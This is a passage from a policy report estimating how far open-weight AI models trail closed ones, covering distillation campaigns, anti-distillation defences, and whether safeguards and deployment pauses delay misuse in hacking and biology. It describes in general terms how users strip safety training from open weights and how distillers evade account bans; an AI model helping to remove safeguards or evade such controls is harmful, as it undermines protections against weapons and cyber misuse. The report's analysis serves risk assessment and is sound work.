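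Kimi K3's results show that some of the disagreement between lag estimates reflects real differences between skills. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 has a lag of 95 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 scored 32% in the UK AISI / CAISI evaluation, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% in CAISI's July assessment. The two runs are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, but that 3-point difference is much smaller than the 9-point gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5.

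The effect of private tests is the largest of these measured so far. The three-to-four-month figures for general ability are therefore more likely to understate the lag on unfamiliar work than to overstate it. AISI's hacking estimates deserve more weight for safety planning, because AISI built the tests itself and the tests measure a dangerous skill directly.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Whether the lag appears to be shrinking or growing depends heavily on the starting date. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent leading models, with a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart.

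The peak may partly reflect the choice of index. yaroslavvb scored every model on the current version of the Intelligence Index, which uses hard tests from 2026, and there DeepSeek-V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores models on benchmarks from their own era, put DeepSeek-V3 almost level with GPT-4o, at 94.1 to 95.5. GPT-4o was seven and a half months old when DeepSeek-V3 came out. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the first closed model to score higher than DeepSeek-V3 was o1-preview, which was three and a half months older. If the lag in December 2024 was closer to four months than ten, most of the later narrowing disappears.

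The evidence that the lag has narrowed is stronger for hacking. Using similar tests, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026. But AISI later concluded from Kimi K3.1 Pro that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The lag appears to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stopped narrowing, at least for now.

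Impressions of the lag can change quickly, as they did in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two months in which American companies released one leading model after another while Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper ones. Many people concluded that the gap was widening again. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis calculated that publishing its weights would cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3.

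*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores from that day in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. By 4 December, after new closed releases, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points. The gap had roughly quadrupled in six weeks and was back to its earlier size.

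Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models might pull away in future because their developers may be able to train directly on user feedback. It also treats the long-run gap as a question of economics more than of ability. For now, the general estimates show no steady trend. Raschka's figures for leading models rose and fell between two and just over four months from 2024 to 2026, so a company has little basis for assuming that the lag will grow or soon vanish.

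### Biological capability

There is much less evidence on biology, although biological weapons are the danger that company policies most often cover. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague to compare with the other estimates, and the finding does not separate biology from hacking.

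Government tests do not measure how far open models lag in the biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but graded only whether it answered and in how much detail, so a wrong answer would score as well as an equally detailed correct one. On the graduate-level science questions, which include biology, Mythos Preview scored 92.9% and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, Mythos Preview scored 83% and GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%. Neither of these science tests covers the laboratory planning and troubleshooting that weapon-making could involve.

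The lag estimates for hacking also can't be applied to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, and developers can improve one skill without the other. A company with a biological weapons threshold therefore has no reliable public figure for how soon an open-weight model will cross it. The company could run its own biological weapons evaluations on each leading open-weight model to find out when one has crossed the threshold.

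### The main estimates

The table gives backward-looking lags. Where an estimate covers a single open-weight model, the method column names it.

| Date | Source | Domain | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Average on the ECI since January 2023 | 3 months, about 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Daily average on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points; 6 months with strict matching |
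| 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | General | Time between first crossings of score thresholds | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General | Equal score on the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | Item response theory, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | Item response theory, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Short tasks and long simulated attacks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
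| July 2026 | scaling01 | General | Nearest closed models on the ECI, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | Furniture assembly test | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | General | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | Index of about fifteen benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Equal score on the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days; 64 on release |
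| Late 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 to published weights |

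## Distillation and the other reasons open models catch up

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the best closed models with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. US officials mostly credit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Several people who build models think distillation matters much less. This disagreement affects scaling commitments because the more rivals rely on distillation, the more a deployment pause slows them down.

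### How distillation works

In the technical sense, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Rivals can't do this with most closed models, whose developers don't reveal the probabilities. In the everyday sense, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* separates from the technical one, distillation means training a weaker model on text that a stronger model wrote. It usually takes four steps:

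1. The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models at the institute Ai2, says this is often the hardest part. Posting as natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he puts typical collections at around a million prompts.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. It also wants the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, though closed developers usually show customers only a summary of it.
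3. It discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, which is called fine-tuning. The student picks up the teacher's manner along with its methods, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude.
4. It then applies reinforcement learning. The student attempts many problems itself, a program or another model marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts have to be the student's own, so the teacher's answers cannot replace this step.

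Distillation lets developers reuse answers that were expensive to produce. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

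A teacher can also write new tasks, clean up data or mark the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand cite a final training run with some 20 to 40 million attempts and argue that paying a top closed model to mark that many would cost too much and slow the run down.

### What the student learns

Distillation mostly helps a student model start solving problems it could not solve before. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same maths questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat distillation alone, and the combination beat both. But when the models had many attempts at each question, the distilled ones solved more questions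 than those trained only by reinforcement learning. Distillation had enabled the models to solve more problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning then made them solve those problems reliably.

The gains from distillation depend on how hard the task is. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned from the reasoning of small GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On competition-style problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without a teacher's reasoning.

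Training a student model on a teacher's answers without the reasoning can even lower its performance. In *DistillGuard* (2026), one student's score on a maths test fell from 68.4% to 31.4% after it was trained on answers alone.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert and Brand say many researchers have tried and failed to improve a leading public set of reasoning examples by using stronger teachers. The set still relies on an old 32-billion-parameter model. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It tested a variant of distillation in which the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them token by token. No outside teacher was worth the compute, and plain reinforcement learning generally did better. The only teacher that worked consistently was a further-trained copy of the student. Students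 got closer to teachers whose likely next tokens already resembled their own, though this pattern comes from a few small models.

Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they often lose the teacher's safety training, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes. That loss is a serious problem for misuse thresholds, because the student can acquire a dangerous ability without the teacher's refusals.

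### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek ran the best-known public test of distillation in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5 on answers from its own model R1. Epoch AI gives the results on a mathematics olympiad qualifier (AIME), a set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Sizes count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
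|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but less than half on the GPQA science questions, where guessing alone scores 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. Because the estimated savings vary so much between tests, they are a poor guide to general ability.

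Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for general ability several-fold. One piece of evidence is that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. But performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, and on that scale a threefold reduction closes about half of a tenfold gap and a fivefold reduction about 70%. If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation explains much, but not all, of how open models catch up.

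A newer measurement supports this. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that the Apertus developers distilled small models from their own 8-billion-parameter model at a tenth to half the cost of comparable small models. However, they could use the teacher model's full output probabilities, which a rival distilling from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models cannot.

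Other developers have trained reasoning models without distilling a rival's model. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning examples. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, cites this as proof that a teacher model is convenient but not necessary. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes a reasoning model that was trained without distillation from other companies' models and that people preferred to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. Beren doubts that Microsoft could remove every trace of other models' reasoning from its data, since so much of that reasoning is now on the internet. Microsoft also has plenty of compute, so its success does not prove that a company with less could do the same.

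### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the developers from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to grade answers and reword replies to politically sensitive questions.

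Lambert converted these figures into training data in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they total 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. He thought this was enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek obtained 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's small number of exchanges therefore doesn't rule out a real effect, though much of what it asked for was not reasoning.

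The US government took up the accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

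The advisory's evidence for "core" is the scale and sophistication of the collection, which shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped. Some details are also hard to reconcile with the release dates. Most of the teacher models it lists for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because it became public only weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The advisory and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot collected the data too late for it to matter much.

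Chinese officials responded at talks in Chengdu in July by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters investigation. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents that Reuters reviewed do not resolve this disagreement, since many concern smaller models for ordinary industrial use.

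All the parties have a stake in the answer they give. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Lambert has long defended open models, and Beren's employer, Zyphra, distils from other models too. The builders' case is still stronger, because they explain how the training works, while the government relies mainly on how much data the companies took.

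### Other ways to catch up

Published research and imitation help every follower, even one that never uses a rival's model. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Chinese developers also publish their methods and build on one another's. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) considers this a major advantage over the secrecy of American companies.

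Epoch AI doubts that any of this offsets a tenfold compute gap. American companies also read Chinese papers, and even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they still have to do their own research.

Methods also spread when staff change labs, but people move in both directions, and the leading labs pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

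DeepSeek has invented more efficient training methods, including one for reinforcement learning that researchers elsewhere now use. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took a tenth of the compute that o1 did. Once DeepSeek publishes its methods, the leaders can use them too, and they have more hardware for testing new ideas. More efficient algorithms are therefore a better explanation of how followers reach a given level of ability with less hardware than of why the leaders fail to extend their lead.

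The gap in computing power may be smaller than the gap in spending. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers gained much more computing power in the first half of 2026, through smuggled chips and data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese chips are also improving, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a large model entirely on them. Chinese developers have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their hardware free for research. They can also work around a chip shortage by using American models through paid accounts to generate training data, because the models run on the American companies' hardware.

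Developers who are behind can also buy training materials they used to lack. On a visit in the spring of 2026, Lambert and Brand found Chinese developers using surprisingly little outside training data. By August, Lambert was hearing that American data companies were selling Chinese developers reinforcement learning environments (sets of automatically graded tasks), possibly the same ones American developers use.

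These factors shorten the open-closed lag only if the followers release their weights. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later planned a closed successor and then said it would "eventually" publish versions of it. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba has changed course more than once. It was moving towards closed releases early in 2026, then announced an open-weight flagship in July, around when President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a speech.

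### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which made large gains in programming and hacking, two months after publishing GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, which is the model produced by the initial training on huge amounts of text. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote. It attributes the gains to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute for the later stages of training. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert argues that nobody can distil environments, or the systems needed to run them at scale.

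He gives several other reasons for Z.ai's results. The company has worked on this line of models since 2021 and has close ties to Tsinghua University. GLM-5.3 handles only text and probably covers fewer kinds of work than its American rivals. Z.ai may also care more about public benchmark scores, because they affect its share price. But he thinks release speed matters most. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months, which gives Z.ai time to improve its own.

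Z.ai's account does not rule out distillation, because fine-tuning on another model's answers is a form of post-training. The three US agencies say that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The case shows that a developer can move much closer to the frontier in two months without training a new base model. Developers that work this way do not need the three months that Epoch AI allows for a new training run.

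### Blocking distillation

Companies ban the accounts they catch, but new accounts replace them. Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. The US agencies say Chinese companies also buy subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and switch automatically to another supplier when one blocks them. The agencies recommend that American companies share what they detect, since each sees only part of a campaign.

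Hiding the reasoning is the most common technical defence. *DistillGuard* and *The Distillation Game* both support it, finding that students generally learned less from summaries or bare answers than from full reasoning. But both tested their students straight after distillation. When Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. The teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on maths, so the result may not hold for large models or other skills.

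The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, which changes a teacher model's outputs so that a student model trained on them performs worse. Reinforcement learning erased the damage to the student at the low and middle settings, and even the low setting cut the teacher's own score by 10%. A company could spare honest customers by altering only the answers to suspicious accounts, but the defence would then miss any distiller the company failed to detect.

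Refusing a whole category of requests looks more promising when the category is dangerous. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's block on cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival developer from using it to improve a model's hacking skills. But a company cannot refuse all mathematics or programming requests without turning away paying customers. Javaheri and colleagues also favour looking for patterns across many requests, though current systems seem to detect these only after the fact.

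Companies have little legal recourse against distillation so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones, but distillation is not a crime, and the accused companies are in China. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry them. Lambert considers chips a better target, since blocking physical goods is easier than blocking text. The US government announced further chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, but distillation partly undercuts them by letting Chinese developers use the results of American computing power.

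These defences all lose value as open-weight models improve, because anyone can distil from a downloaded model without an account. A follower also has little reason to pay for a closed teacher model if distilling from a weaker open one works just as well.

### How far withholding a model slows followers

The surest way to stop rivals from distilling a model is not to release it. How much this achieves depends on a quantity that can be called theta (θ):

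θ = months of delay to the follower ÷ months the leader withholds its model

Suppose that if a developer released a new closed model as soon as it was completed, an open-weight model would match it five months later. The developer instead withholds the closed model for three months. The open-weight model then arrives five months after the closed model's completion if theta is 0, about six months after if theta is 0.3, and eight months after if theta is 1.

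Let s be the share of a follower's monthly progress that depends on using the leader's newest model. If the leader withholds that model for w months and the follower then continues at its normal speed, the follower arrives s × w months late. In this simple model, theta, the follower's delay per month of withholding, equals s. It is lower if the follower makes up lost progress by distilling more after the release, or if another company sells an equally good teacher model in the meantime.

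*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of AI competition between two countries, likewise divides the follower's progress into its own work and knowledge that spreads from the leader. But knowledge also spreads through papers, staff and announcements, none of which requires a release. Theta includes only the progress that a release makes possible. It approaches 1 if followers can advance only by copying the newest model, all frontier companies withhold their models at the same time, and no open-weight substitute exists. It approaches 0 if followers rely on their own reinforcement learning, or if they can learn as much from older and rival models.

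The best evidence for a high theta comes from MiniMax's campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently valued access to the newest model. Epoch AI also warns that followers would struggle to keep up through distillation if the leaders kept their best models private or offered them only to selected customers.

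Most of the other evidence points to a low value. If Lambert is right that Fable 5 came too late to help Kimi K3, then withholding Fable 5 for those few weeks would not have delayed Kimi K3. He and Brand put the benefit of distilling a specialised skill at "a few months on a specific domain", which is much less than a few months on everything. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from a different newsletter, answers "Not really" to the question of whether delayed or restricted releases would hold Chinese developers back. It predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which lack the data that Alibaba and ByteDance can draw from their other businesses. It also predicted that Chinese developers would respond by building a domestic data industry, and Lambert reported the first signs of one within months.

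Mythos Preview provides a rough test of how much withholding a model delays open ones. Anthropic gave it to partners in April 2026, about two months before the public got the comparable Fable 5. Open-weight models had been matching closed models' hacking skills four to seven months after release. GLM-5.3's weights came out 4.7 months after the partners got access. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, it arrived at most 0.7 months later than the usual lag would predict, so theta, the delay per month of withholding, is at most about 0.35. If only Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a match, after seven months, theta could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, which is too wide a range to be useful.

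The test has two other weaknesses. Fable 5 refused hacking questions even after June, so Anthropic withheld that skill for more than two months, which would lower theta further. Z.ai could also have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead, which had been public since April. The result therefore describes what happens when one company holds back while a competitor sells a similar model, which is the usual situation for a company acting alone.

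The estimate of theta that best fits this evidence is between 0 and 0.3 for one company that withholds a model for a few months. The estimate would be higher, perhaps around 0.5, if all the leading closed developers withheld their models together for a year, since followers would run out of new models to distill from but would still have their own research.

Theta may also differ between dangers. A program can check automatically whether a cyberattack worked, so a follower can train its model in hacking with reinforcement learning and needs no teacher. Laboratory procedures in biology are harder to check, which makes an expert teacher's answers harder to replace. Withholding a model could therefore slow followers more at a biological weapons threshold than at a hacking one. A company might get much of the same effect by releasing the model and reliably refusing dangerous biology questions,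 as Anthropic did for hacking with Fable 5.

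## What safeguards and pauses achieve at different lags

If a month of withholding a model delays open-weight developers by only about a week, a deployment pause looks like poor value. Sceptics go further and doubt that guarding a closed model achieves much either. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An open-weight model will match any dangerous capability of a closed model within L months.
2. Anyone can remove the open-weight model's safeguards.
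3. People who want to misuse AI will switch to the open-weight model.
4. Guarding the closed model therefore only postpones the harm by L months.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, makes this case at length. It answers an earlier essay by Amodei, which proposed many defences against dangerous AI but never mentioned open models in nearly 20,000 words. Most of those defences assume that attackers cannot get the weights. The reply still calls open models a public good and opposes regulating them today.

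The argument is sound within its limits, but calling the result "only" a postponement assumes that a delay of L months has little value. The argument also treats the dangerous capability as a single thing that attackers either have or lack.

### A substitute without working safeguards

The claim about timing is well supported for hacking. Most measured lags fall between three and seven months, while the February essay assumed six to twelve. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the lag at about six months and predicts it will stay there. No reliable figure exists for biological weapons.

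An open-weight model that matches a closed one also becomes available only if a developer chooses to publish it, but one willing developer is enough. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals and filters, and the developer can't cut them off by closing an account. Safeguards can also fail by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to ordinary work, and standard tests often missed the change.

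Two things slow an attacker down. The attacker has to train the model in any skill that the developer kept out of the training data, and people who lack the hardware must use a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban customers. But an attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent servers and run the model on them. For anyone with some technical skill and a modest budget, the premise that safeguards can be removed is close to true.

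### Who switches

The claim that misusers will switch is the weakest of the three. Price does not stop them, since open-weight models are usually cheaper. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of model traffic on a personal website, puts GLM-5.2's price at a tenth of Fable 5's. The saving per task can be smaller than the difference in list prices, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. Habit, or not knowing that an alternative exists, is more likely to hold people back.

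The best evidence on switching comes from June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost its strongest public model, Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June and switched it off worldwide on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US export-control directive had barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the only way to comply immediately was to disable both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available. Although a government order caused the shutdown, its effect on the public was much the same as that of a pause under a scaling commitment.

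The timing suited Z.ai, which launched GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown, according to *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026), and published the weights within days. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Claude's programming tool can label each proposed code change with the model that helped write it, so Hua could see which model the developers used.

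| Period | Share of labelled changes naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| Fable 5 suspended | 0.9% |
| Fable 5 back, 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the changes were labeled Opus 4.8. Most of this work therefore moved to the next-best model from the same company within a day. But the labels cover only work done with Claude, so a developer who switched to GLM-5.2 would not appear in these figures.

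*Quantitative Analysis* partly fills that gap with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while Z.ai's rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. Users leaving Anthropic can explain only part of Z.ai's gain, which was more than twice Anthropic's loss. DeepSeek and Google also lost share, and a strong new model attracts users whether or not a rival is offline. Anthropic's total traffic on the service fell by only about 5%.

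Fable 5's return showed that small obstacles can limit how much a model is used. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that from 8 July subscribers had to pay for it separately with credits. Anthropic had also capped weekly use. Most of the developers' labelled work stayed on other models. They had little reason to mind, because Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

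None of this shows what a criminal would do. A programmer who loses Fable 5 can carry on with Opus 4.8, but someone Anthropic blocks from getting weapons instructions will find safeguards on its other strong models too, and so has more reason to switch to another company's model. That model might not need to be open-weight. Anthropic argued that the hacking ability behind the June directive was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

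I would expect partial switching among misusers, weighted towards the most capable.

 

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed developer blocks 100 would-be attackers a month, and that 80 of them switch to an open-weight model once one is good enough. After the lag ends, the safeguards still stop the other 20 each month. They probably prevent less than 20% of the harm, because people who cannot find and run another model are also less likely to carry out an attack.

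For biological weapons, the people who would not switch to an open model after a refusal may matter more than those who would. Amodei worries mainly about unskilled and disturbed individuals whom AI could raise to an expert's level. *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that past bioterrorists were mostly incompetent, citing Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups and individuals, in which the median number of deaths is zero. Such people may well give up after a refusal. Safeguards will deter fewer of them if hosting companies make unguarded open-weight models as easy to use as a chat site.

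### The moving band of capability

Even if every misuser switched to open-weight models, closed developers' safeguards would still restrict access to the abilities that only the best closed models have. Each of these abilities becomes available without safeguards after L months, but by then closed models have gained new ones. The sceptical conclusion is therefore right about each individual capability, but as long as the lag lasts, some capabilities will be available only in models with safeguards.

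The size of the band grows with the lag:

average number of dangerous abilities in the band = new dangerous abilities per month × L

If closed models gain one dangerous ability every three months and open models follow one month later, then two-thirds of the time closed models have no dangerous ability that open models lack. With a four-month lag, they always have one or two such abilities, and with an 18-month lag they have six.

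The gap between open and closed models is widest on hard tasks. 赵 reports in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”* that GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on one test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8, but only 13 against 26 on a harder one. In July, Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed models badly on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

How much protection this gives depends on whether serious harm requires the newest abilities. Hua suggests that Fable 5 made so little difference because developers mostly hand over tasks that older models can already do. Much crime is probably similar, since an attacker who exploits known flaws in neglected software does not need the best model. The usual biological weapons threshold is also fixed, at the ability to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Once an open-weight model has that ability, guarding a better closed model does little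 to reduce that danger. Guarding the closed model matters more for dangers that require more advanced abilities, such as designing new weapons or finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the band in an exchange reproduced in the February essay. He thought an open-weight model as capable as a February 2027 model might appear in 2028, and that by then much stronger closed systems would probably catch any terrorist group using it or, failing that, limit the damage. He said he was not confident of this.

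The essay replies that such protection would require surveillance of AI users worldwide, which no country could impose alone and few AI leaders want. It adds that models began to help with biological weapons before any system existed that could stop the people using them. The reply is persuasive, and the measured lag strengthens it, because Kokotajlo assumed a lead of about a year, roughly two or three times the lead closed developers have had in hacking.

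### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the value of safeguards and pauses changes with the lag. A closed developer has a model with a dangerous capability at month 0, and an open-weight model with the same capability arrives at month L. Defenders can start work with the closed model at month 0, and defences that reduce the danger are ready at month d. The calculation assumes that everyone misusing the closed model switches to the open-weight one as soon as it arrives.

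If the closed model's safeguards work from the start:

months protected by safeguards = min(L, d)

Protection matters only until month d, when defences are ready and the danger has passed. If open models lag closed ones by 4 months and defences take 12 months, safeguards protect for the first 4 months and leave the other 8 unprotected.

Now suppose the developer also withholds the model from the public for p months. Each month of withholding delays the open-weight model by theta (θ) months, so:

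months added by a deployment pause = min(θ × p, max(0, d − L))

The second term is there because a delay helps only while defences are unfinished. The table gives the unprotected period for a six-month pause with d = 12.

| Lag | Safeguards alone (same as θ = 0) | With pause, θ = 0.5 | With pause, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
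| 18 months | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |

The formula is wrong for one entry, the one-month lag with a theta of 0.5. It gives 8 unprotected months, but the correct figure is 10. A follower working at half speed would finish its last month of work in two months, and the rest of the pause would not delay anyone.

With an 18-month lag, defences are ready before the open-weight model arrives, so safeguards are enough and the pause adds nothing. With a short lag, safeguards stop helping before defences are ready. A pause could then help a lot, but only if followers depend heavily on the leader's newest model. Evidence on distillation suggests that theta, which measures this dependence, is between 0 and 0.3 when one company acts alone. At 0.3, a six-month pause with a four-month lag gains about 1.7 months.

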